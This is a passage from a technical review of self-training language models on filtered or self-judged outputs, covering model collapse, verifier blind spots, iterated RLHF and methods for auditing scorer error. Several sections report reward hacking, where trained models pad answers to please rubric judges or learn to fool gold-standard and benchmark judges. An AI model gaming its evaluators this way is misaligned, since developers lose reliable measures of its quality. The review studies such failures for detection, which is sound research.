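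People's standards may also shift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes users who gradually come to prefer whatever the model usually produces. In this setting, when the model trains only on its own selected outputs, almost any response can become permanently dominant if it starts with a large enough lead. This would weaken the case for retraining a scorer on fresh human labels, because the labels would partly reflect the errors the developer wanted to correct.

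### Verification and model collapse

Theories of pass/fail filters start from the more pessimistic finding that models trained on other models' outputs often perform worse than models trained on real data, a problem called model collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that retraining on purely synthetic data without selection can't improve on the first version. Drawing more samples only brings the error closer to its starting level. Improvement requires information from outside the loop, which a verifier can supply.

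Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how good the verifier has to be. They study a classification problem with two possible labels. A model labels the data, correctly with probability p, and a verifier passes a fraction t of the correct labels and a fraction f of the wrong ones. A new model trains on the labels that pass. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if

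$$p > \frac{f}{t+f}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the right answers if p is lower. Rearranging the formula shows that the condition is a precision above one half. The earlier filter, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, would therefore need a model that gets more than 10% of labels right. Without a verifier, t and f are equal and the model must get more than half of them right.

The threshold is so sharp because a model trained on unlimited data outputs the majority label for every input, and with only two labels, all wrong answers to a question are identical. When wrong responses differ from each other, as the wrong programs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment probably did, a model can learn to give correct ones even if they make up less than half the data. The theorem also covers only one round.

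Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. When they generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2%. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

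A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, training on those selected by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model worked about as well as training on a random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Training on the summaries Llama 2 selected itself produced a better model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn, so some of this gain may have come from the choice of articles rather than from better summaries.

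### Convergence to what the verifier knows

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses many rounds of filtering and retraining for a linear regression model, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The goal is to estimate the true weights, θ\*. The verifier has its own rough idea of the weights, centred on θ_c, and passes a data point if the outcome is close enough to what θ_c predicts. In each round, the current model generates outcomes, the verifier filters them, and a new model is fitted to the ones that pass.

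Filtering removes outcomes far from the verifier's predictions, so each new model moves towards θ_c. The expected squared distance after k rounds is at most

$$E\|\hat\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,E\|\hat\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

where ρ is less than 1. If the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the noise term vanishes and the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

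Suppose a single weight has a true value of 10 and the model starts at 7. The verifier is centred on 11, and each round halves the model's distance to that centre. The model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, so its error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds and then rises towards 1, which is still better than where it started. If the verifier were centred on 14, the model would move to 10.5, then 12.25, and eventually 14, where its error would be 4. The model would keep improving towards the true value only if the verifier were unbiased, with its centre at 10.

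Even with an unbiased verifier, training needs many rounds. One round with unlimited samples removes the sampling noise but only part of the original model's error, because the accepted outcomes still come from that model. Unlike the early rounds of best-of-n, these rounds can't be replaced by drawing more samples at the start.

Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image generator, which improved quickly and then levelled off, and did so sooner with a weaker verifier. They acknowledge that linear regression has a single correct set of weights, while a language model may not. The pass rate also doesn't show when a biased verifier stops helping and starts doing harm. In the example with a centre of 11, the pass rate rises as the model moves from 7 to 10 and keeps rising as the model moves past 10.

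## What have experiments with repeated rounds found?

In most experiments, the gains shrink quickly, often to almost nothing after two or three rounds. In theory, either a biased scorer or a loss of variation in response quality could cause this. Telling the two apart requires a scorer that makes no mistakes, either used from the start or swapped in once the gains have shrunk.

### Shrinking gains with a perfect verifier

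Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, eliminated scorer error. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs to reproduce text transformations, such as reformatting a date, from two examples of each. An interpreter ran each program on examples the model hadn't seen, and only programs that handled those correctly went into the training data. Strozzi ran two rounds, training each new version of the model on that round's programs alone, and repeated the whole process four times.

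The main measure was the share of 200 test tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. On easier tasks, this share rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, averaged over the four runs. On harder tasks, it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8, although one run had a slightly larger gain in the second round (3.9 points, compared with 3.2 in the first).

Gains can therefore shrink even when the scorer has no noise, so a plateau alone is not evidence of selection on noise. The normal model also predicts shrinking gains when training doesn't restore variation. In the earlier best-of-16 example, a perfect scorer would raise quality by 1.77 in the first round, 0.96 in the second and 0.52 in the third, with an error share of zero in every round.

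Strozzi also compared the original and trained models with more attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once.

| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

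In all four runs, the trained model did better with 8 attempts but worse with 64. Self-training made common solutions more common and some rare ones rarer. This is expected given how tasks enter the training data. With eight samples, a task the model solves once in 64 attempts has about a 12% chance of contributing a correct program, while a task it solves half the time almost always contributes one.

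The number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the kept training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so a developer who checked only the variety of that data would have missed the narrowing in the model.

It's less clear how far this result extends. Strozzi used one model, one small programming language and two rounds. Strozzi also notes that a study of much longer reinforcement learning reported that the trained model solved problems the original model never solved. Training only on correct responses the model already produces does not directly teach it solutions it never samples.

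Earlier work had linked plateaus to a loss of variety. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *B-STAR* that ReST-EM and similar forms of repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning stopped improving after three to five rounds. They ran nine rounds with Mistral 7B on competition mathematics, drawing 32 solutions per problem. When they kept every solution with the right final answer, accuracy gains slowed and the variety of equations in correct solutions fell sharply. The model's chance of producing at least one correct solution in many samples first rose, then fell almost to the level of a model fine-tuned only on the original dataset.

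Zeng and colleagues' method, B-STaR, chooses a new sampling temperature and reward-model threshold in each round. It raised the temperature from 0.5 in the first round to about 1.1 in most later rounds, which made the samples more varied. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, reached 27.8%, compared with 23.2% for the same kind of training with fixed settings. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy was 53.8% with B-STaR and 46.8% with fixed settings.

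Adjusting only the temperature produced most of the improvement on GSM8K (53.1%) but less than half of it on MATH (25.0%). This looks at least partly like the theoretical case in which restoring variation keeps the gains going. The threshold also mattered, so a lack of variation wasn't the only limit.

### When the model judges its own answers

A model that filters its own responses has no outside information about which are right, but it can still improve if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage with the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of the responses after filtering minus the average before. When the model is its own scorer, this gap is the quality gain, R (or π − p for pass/fail verdicts).

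Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem, then reasoned about each answer and judged it correct or incorrect. They trained the model on the answers it accepted and measured the gap again. At every size, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. When the models judged answers without reasoning first, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was near zero after one round.

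When the gap reaches zero, the accepted answers are no better than the rejected ones. If the filter still rejects some answers, the selection differential is positive but the quality gain is zero, so the error share is 100%. Breeders saw the same thing in the fruit flies that stopped responding to selection for alcohol resistance.

This has two possible causes under the formula R = iρσ_q. The model's verdicts may have become less accurate (ρ), or its answers to each problem may have become too similar in quality (σ_q). Song and colleagues found signs of the second. Over the rounds, the chance of getting at least one correct answer rose with a few samples per problem but fell with many, as in Strozzi's experiment. They suggest that the model rejects correct but rare answers and settles on wrong ones for some problems. That would involve both causes, because bad verdicts in early rounds would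 remove the variation that later rounds need.

Measuring the gap separately from the trained model's accuracy also revealed a misleading gain. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were more accurate than the filtered data they had trained on. They had learned to put their answers in the format the automatic grader needed. Training on a random control could have produced much of the same improvement.

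On some tasks, filtering gains almost nothing even in the first round. Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of trivia questions correctly, but filtering by their own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to about 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing because they couldn't check solutions reliably.

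### Replacing the judge after the gains have shrunk

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the judge is the limit, using logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle and checked each solution several times. Solutions it marked correct often enough became good examples, and those it marked incorrect often enough became bad ones.

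Qi and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. They trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. In each round they tried four thresholds for how consistent the model's verdicts had to be, then started the next round from the model trained with the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. They also tried replacing the model's verdicts with an exact check in each round.

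| Round | Accuracy, best setting | Accuracy, average of four settings | Accuracy with an exact check in this round | Share of the exact check's gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.0% | | | |
| 1 | 40.7% | 39.6% | 46.6% | 62% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 42.2% | 53.2% | 21% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 42.4% | 52.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the gain from the model's own verdicts, at the best setting, by the gain from an exact check starting from the same model. This ratio falls from 62% to 9%. After two rounds of judging itself, the model could still improve by 9.3 points with an exact check, but by only 0.8 with its own verdicts. The plateau here came mostly from the model's judging, because the exact check would have had nothing to select on if the solutions had stopped varying in quality.

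This resembles the theory that a model converges to its verifier's knowledge. The first round removes many of the errors that the model can detect, and later rounds can remove few of the others. Qi and colleagues found that the model's verdicts on the training puzzles were more accurate after the first round than before. That needn't contradict the table, since the model can become more accurate overall while still missing the errors it would have to catch to improve further.

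Even the third round's small gain, from 43.3% to 44.1%, is doubtful. The 44.1% is the score of the best of four models trained in that round, so it is probably inflated. The four averaged 42.4%, which is below the 43.3% of the model they all started from. But that model was also the best of four, so its score may be inflated too, and the third round may have had no effect.

A stronger judge narrowed the difference. With Gemma 3 12B, Qi and colleagues had the model revise its rejected solutions, using the verdicts as feedback. One round of training on the revisions reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for an exact check. New prompts helped the 4-billion-parameter model a little. Again at the best settings, it reached 44.8% when the second round used puzzles with four or five people, compared with 43.3% when it reused the smaller puzzles.

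### Self-rewarding models

Responses to open-ended prompts can't be checked exactly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own responses to such prompts. They first fine-tuned it on human-written answers and examples of judging. In each of two further rounds, the latest model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times on a five-point scale. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one.

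| Measure | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions (NQ) | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |

The win rate rose by 5.4 points and then 5.1, with hardly any sign of a plateau. This looks like the theoretical case in which errors are fresh and variation fully returns, and the new prompts may have helped. But responses also more than doubled in length. If both the model and GPT-4 overrate long answers, an inherited length bias could produce the same steady rise. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers also favoured the later models,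 so the gain is probably not all bias.

The judge's improvement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Yuan and colleagues measured it on the same human-written answers in every round. They didn't test whether the model became better or worse at ranking its own responses as those grew longer. The judge's rank correlation with people was also only 0.28 at the start and 0.35 at the end, much lower than agreement rates of around 80% might suggest.

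When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned only on high-scoring responses, without low-scoring ones for contrast, performance didn't improve. The gains in the table are therefore weak evidence of what rejection-sampling fine-tuning would have achieved with the same judge.

Later experiments reached a limit sooner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) includes a baseline, run for three rounds on two models, in which a language model judges the responses. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with and without an adjustment for response length.

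| Starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 15.36, 17.81 | 14.14, 17.89 | 13.95, 17.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, already trained with DPO | 20.30, 21.31 | 21.80, 22.42 | 16.86, 19.78 |

Both measures fell in the third round for both models, and the Llama model ended up worse than after the first. The paper's own method, which takes its rewards from the trained model's probabilities, also did worse in the third round. These runs reused one set of prompts, and the paper suggests that new prompts might have prevented the decline. It didn't test this, so the decline could equally have come from the model learning to exploit the judge's errors.

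Several successors try to improve the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments and is trained on the results, because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. The method also counteracts the judge's preference for long responses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model compare individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers. These changes may make the judge more reliable, but the same model still produces both the answers and the judgments, so both may contain the same mistakes.

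### Errors that the verifier can't see

A separate verifier can also miss errors, and *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures how many. In the system it studies, a small model answers each question, a stronger model verifies the answer, and a teacher model replaces any answer the verifier rejects. The paper defines the verifier's blind spot as its false positive rate, f, which is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts.

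The blind spot, f, grew as the answering model became more capable. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on GSM8K, f was 0.12 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 14 billion. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot. Song and colleagues similarly found that a fixed verifier improved a stronger model's answers less.

If the false positive rate also rises as one model improves over several rounds, the filter gets worse even though the verifier stays the same. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and the model's success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The table compares a fixed false positive rate with one that rises as much as in Rajput and colleagues' comparison.

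| Success rate | False positive rate | Precision | Quality gain from filtering | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 60% |

Even with a fixed false positive rate, the quality gain shrinks because fewer wrong answers remain. The rising false positive rate cuts the remaining gain by more than half. This calculation uses rates from models of different sizes, so a single model improving through self-training may not follow the same path.

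A stronger verifier can shrink the blind spot. On hard mathematics problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 lowered f from 0.42 to about 0.05. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. In Rajput and colleagues' system, every rejection costs money because the teacher has to answer. The tradeoff would be much better for filtering training data, where rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm.

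Rajput and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on the teacher's corrections and repeated the process. They expected the model to lose the errors that the verifier could detect and keep the ones it couldn't. In their notation, q₀ is the model's initial error rate and β₀ is the initial blind spot. If training has no effect on undetected errors, the error rate of the answers that users receive should settle near

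$$\varepsilon_\infty \approx q_0\,\beta_0$$

If a model is wrong 40% of the time and the verifier misses half of its errors, the error rate would settle at about 20%. It could be lower if fixing detected errors also fixed some undetected ones.

The experiment with real models couldn't test this prediction because the training made the model worse. For a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while an untrained copy stayed near 13%. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% throughout, which shows that such an estimate can stay flat while quality deteriorates. Rajput and colleagues made only one training run, so the exact path of the error rate is uncertain, but the difference between 3% and 14% or more is too large to be chance.

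The evidence for the predicted pattern comes from a simulation with a simple classifier that did improve with training. The simulated verifier accepted everything in one region of the inputs and was accurate almost everywhere else. Over eight rounds, the error rate of delivered answers fell from 33.4% to 24.9% and levelled off, while the verifier's estimate of that rate was 4.6%. With a perfect verifier, the error rate fell to zero.

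Another version of the simulation also trained the classifier on its own accepted answers, which is closer to reward-filtered training. The delivered error rate then levelled off higher, at 29.6%, because the accepted answers included mistakes that the verifier had missed. Even so, the classifier fixed some errors in the region where the verifier could not detect them. By design, those errors never received corrections, so some floor on the error rate was almost inevitable. The rise in that floor from training on accepted mistakes is more informative.

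Zhou and colleagues' three rounds of game-writing are the closest real example, because the share of games that launched rose much faster than the share that also matched the brief.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A developer can try to remove a reward model's blind spots by collecting new labels on the latest language model's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, usually with eight random seeds per method. They optimised a 410-million-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, not by filtering. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of human labellers, compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

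In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the divergence from the starting model passed about 200, and it fell below zero while training was still optimising the reward model's score. By the fourth round, the reward model's scores were much closer to the gold scores, and the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in every version of the method.

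This broadly supports the theoretical case in which retraining reduces the losses from unfamiliar responses. Wolf and colleagues varied three choices that affect how well retraining works. The first was which preference data to use. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, but it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, which would have helped even without new responses. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, kept the amount of data constant and still improved greatly on the first round. New responses must therefore account for part of the benefit, and extra data for some of the rest.

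They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither method did noticeably better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round, and so did using the lowest score from any of the models.

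Results depended heavily on which model each round started from. Returning to the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's model, training couldn't undo the damage from early overoptimisation, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Those models' outputs had also become less varied, which left less to optimise. Starting from a point between the old and new models gave steady improvement on average, but it couldn't recover the worst runs.

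The derivation from Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues from the last and that the gains add up. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, continuing from the previous round's model worked worst, probably because the first round went far past the peak in gold reward. The derivation holds only if each round stops early enough. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but gives up the accumulated gains, so each round can improve on the last only through a better reward model.

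Filtering is much less likely to overshoot so badly. Even best-of-1,000 has a divergence of only 5.91, while the first round collapsed at 200. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Still, a developer who filters gently and retrains the reward model has more reason to continue from the latest model than these results alone suggest.

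### The studies compared

The table lists successive gains in round order. A dash means the main results don't report the scorer's own score separately. The causes are the most likely explanations, and only Strozzi's perfect verifier and Qi and colleagues' exact check isolate a single cause reasonably well.

| Study | Scorer | Rounds | Rise in score | True gain | Likely cause of the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
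| Strozzi | Exact verifier | 2 | Same as true gain | 7.2, then 1.9 points (easier tasks); 5.1, then 2.8 (harder tasks) | Fewer reachable tasks left and less varied attempts |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed settings | Answer check and reward model | 9 | — | 23.2% on MATH, against 17.0% for ordinary fine-tuning | Less varied solutions, and settings that didn't adapt |
| Song and colleagues | The model itself | 2–3 until the plateau | — | Quality gain from filtering falls almost to zero | Less varied answers, partly through the model's own wrong verdicts |
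| Qi and colleagues | The model itself | 3 | — | 9.7, 2.6, then 0.8 points at the best settings | The model's errors as a judge |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model itself | 2 | — | Uncertain; win rate judged by GPT-4 rose 5.4, then 5.1 points | No plateau yet; longer responses may explain part of the rise |
| *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, judge baseline | A language model judge | 3 | — | Uncertain; both win rates fell in round 3 | Reused prompts or exploited judge errors |
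| Rajput and colleagues, simulation | Verifier with a blind region | 8 | Estimated error about 4.6% at the end | Delivered error fell from 33.4% to 24.9% | Errors that the verifier accepts |
| Zhou and colleagues | Launch check | 3 | Launch rate rose from 8.8% to 42.2% | Games matching the brief rose from 5.0% to 14.4% | No plateau yet; the check ignores the brief |
| Wolf and colleagues | Reward model retrained each round | 4 | Moves closer to the gold reward | Gold reward rises, then flattens after about three rounds | Less reward model error left to correct, and a return to the original model each round |

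## How can the error share be measured in a real training run?

Several of the experiments with repeated rounds didn't report both the scorer's score and an independent measure of quality, so their error shares are unknown. A developer can get both figures by having a sample of the responses rated again after selection. Breeders do much the same when they calculate realised heritability. The equivalent for filtered data is realised reliability, which is the kept responses' advantage in quality divided by their advantage in score. The error share is one minus this ratio.

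### Rating the kept responses again

For best-of-n, the procedure has five steps.

1. Score every response with the training scorer and save all the scores, including those of rejected responses.
2. Select as usual. Calculate how far each kept response scores above the average for its prompt, then average these leads to get the selection differential.
3. Choose some prompts at random. For each one, take the kept response and a few responses drawn at random from the whole group.
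4. Have people, or a trusted scorer that played no part in the selection, rate these responses without knowing which one won.
5. Put the training scores on the same scale as the ratings, then divide the winners' advantage in rating by their advantage in score.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer draws 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The winners' reward model scores are 2.0 points above their groups' averages. For 300 random prompts, two people independently rate the winner and three random responses on a ten-point scale. The winners average 6.85, which is 0.75 higher than the random responses' average of 6.10.

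The developer has to convert the winners' lead of 2.0 reward model points into rating points before comparing it with 0.75. Suppose that, among random responses to the same prompt, the score rises by 0.8 points on average when quality rises by one rating point. The lead is then equivalent to 2.0/0.8 = 2.5 rating points, so realised reliability is 0.75/2.5 = 0.30 and the error share is 70%.

Replacing each score with the average rating of responses that got that score would hide the error, because this shrinks the scores and makes their error share near zero.

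Random noise in the ratings doesn't bias the 0.75, because the raters didn't choose the winners and their errors average out. It does distort the conversion, since noisy ratings exaggerate how much responses differ in quality. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, a comparison with single ratings would suggest that the score rises by only 0.4 per rating point, and realised reliability would come out at 0.15. Two independent ratings of each response, m and m′, solve this problem:

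$$\hat h^2 = \frac{\Delta m}{\Delta r} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, m)}{\mathrm{Cov}(m, m')}$$

Here Δm is the winners' advantage in rating, Δr is their advantage in raw score, and the covariances are taken over random responses to the same prompt. Because the raters' errors are independent, Cov(m, m′) equals the variance of quality. In the example, the formula gives 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.30.

With 300 prompts and ratings this noisy, the realised reliability could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.35 because of sampling error in the 0.75 alone. With 30 prompts, the range would be about 0.15 to 0.45.

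If the developer compares the winners only with rejected responses, the difference overstates the winners' lead over the whole group of n responses, and the developer should multiply it by (n − 1)/n. The correction is small for best-of-16 but halves the difference for best-of-2.

A pass/fail filter needs no conversion. The developer measures the precision by checking a random sample of the responses that passed, and the success rate by checking a random sample of all responses. The precision minus the success rate is the quality gain, and dividing that gain by 1 minus the pass rate gives the realised reliability.

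### When the second scorer makes the same mistakes

Human ratings are expensive, so a developer may prefer to use another model for the audit. The danger is that the second model overrates the same responses as the first. Suppose both scorers are on the quality scale, with equally large errors that have a correlation of c. On average, the second scorer then repeats a fraction c of the error in each winner's score, so the audit finds an apparent reliability of

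$$h^2 + c\,(1 - h^2)$$

The table applies this formula to the invented example, where the true reliability is 0.30.

| Correlation between the scorers' errors | Apparent reliability | Apparent error share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.21 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 0.56 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

The three middle correlations come from the right-or-wrong votes that Hossain and colleagues measured, so the results are rough. The three leading models with a correlation of 0.56 made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, because across six leading models the error correlation averaged 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for models from the same company.

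The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. A weaker judge may therefore be a better auditor than a stronger one. Its independent errors average out over enough responses, whereas shared errors remain at any sample size. The developer still needs some trusted ratings to put the weaker judge's scores on the right scale. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set to find mistakes that judges share.

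One cause of shared errors is that a judge may itself give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked such answers correct, which inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. Its results don't show whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or something else.

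A larger panel does not reliably solve the problem either. Kohli tried established ways of weighting the nine judges' votes, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The same problem can affect research that uses a gold reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that reward hacking may look milder than it is when both reward models were pretrained on the same data.

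### Repeating the check after training

An audit of the kept data can't show what the model learned from it, so the developer has to compare new responses from the original and trained models on prompts not used in training. The table continues the invented example, with every figure converted to rating points.

| | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Scorer error | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
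| Kept data | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 70% |
| Trained model's new responses | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 80% |

The trained model kept 40% of the quality gain but 69% of the scorer error, which could happen if the reward model gave higher scores to a feature that is easy to imitate. A control model trained on random responses would show how much of the 0.30 came from the selection.

Repeated checks matter even more in reinforcement learning, because the model can keep moving towards whatever the scorer overrates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A judge scored its responses against rubrics, lists of criteria written for each question. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies judged new responses against the same rubrics.

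Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training judges, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rise is more informative than the starting level of 39%, because some of these rejections would occur without any training. When a criterion switches from failed to passed, the pass is more likely than usual to be a judging error, even if the model hasn't changed.

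The panel also shared a source of error with the training judge, because both used the same rubrics. After training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, so the model lost little reward by padding its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting and didn't have people check the overall preferences, but the reversal is large enough to show that an audit should sometimes use different instructions as well as different judges.

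They also tested a warning sign that needs no panel. It compares the probability that the model assigns to its own rubric-guided responses with and without the rubric in the prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak judges, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop.

A trained model sometimes misleads the auditor too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against some judges learned to fool both the gold-standard judge and the judge of a public benchmark. A person reading a sample of the responses might have caught this. An automated reviewer may also help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, cites a study in which an auditing agent that didn't see the judge flagged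 all six runs with reward hacking.

### Auditing a loop that selects prompts

Hu and Tang tested the breeder's equation and this kind of audit together on loops that select prompts rather than training data. In each generation, a model writes four new versions of its own instruction. The loop scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction.

Their model of the measured gain has two kinds of error. For candidate k,

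$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

where Δₖ is the real gain over the current instruction, c is an error that all the candidates share, and ηₖ is an error specific to one candidate. If the current instruction was unlucky on these particular questions, for example, c is positive and every candidate looks better than it is. Only the separate errors count towards the reliability of the choice, as noted earlier:

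$$h_w^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the real gains and e_η is that of the separate errors. The winner's reported gain is too high on average by

$$(1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\, i + E[c]$$

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a generation, and i is the selection intensity, which is 1.03 for four candidates. The first term is the error part of the selection differential, as it is for scored responses. The second term averages zero on fresh questions, but may not when the loop reuses the same questions.

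Suppose the candidates' real gains have a standard deviation of 5 points and the separate errors have a variance of 0.05 per question, within the range Hu and Tang observed. With 16 questions, the separate errors have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, reliability is 0.44, and the winner's measured gain is 4.3 points too high. With 256 questions, reliability is 0.93 and the measured gain is 0.4 points too high.

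Keeping only apparent improvements adds more bias. Suppose a candidate is worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the error. It passes only when the error raises its score by more than that, and in those cases it is overrated by 1.53 standard deviations on average. The loop therefore records an average improvement of about half a standard deviation when performance has fallen by a full one.

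For single choices, the formula's predictions were fairly accurate, and with 16 questions at most about half of the winner's measured advantage was real. A loop can also estimate its reliability without held-out questions by comparing the spread of the candidates' scores with the spread that question-level noise would produce. These estimates were off by 0.10 on average, but an estimate from one run with 16 questions was much less precise.

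Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study of complete loops, with four combinations of model and task and eight random seeds for each. The final instruction's score on the selection questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. On one task, classifying bank customers' messages, the score on the selection questions rose by 12.5 points in the loops with 16 questions, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

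More selection questions made the loops' reports more accurate but didn't always improve the instructions. In classifying questions by type, going from 16 to 256 selection questions raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school mathematics, the increase made no clear difference.

Stricter rules for accepting a new instruction didn't help complete runs either. One rule was to choose a candidate on half the questions and accept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, runs using this rule ended 1.6 points below runs that kept the apparent best. Runs that used a pilot run to shrink the measured gains ended 2.1 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant.

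The shrinkage rule had worked better in tests of single decisions on fresh questions. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing a question set already makes the simple rule stricter. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those questions, and later candidates have to beat that score. Fewer harmful candidates pass as a result, but some good ones may fail too.

A small audit worked better. The table compares ways of estimating a loop's total gain when it selects on 16 questions. The real gain in this setting averaged 6.2 points.

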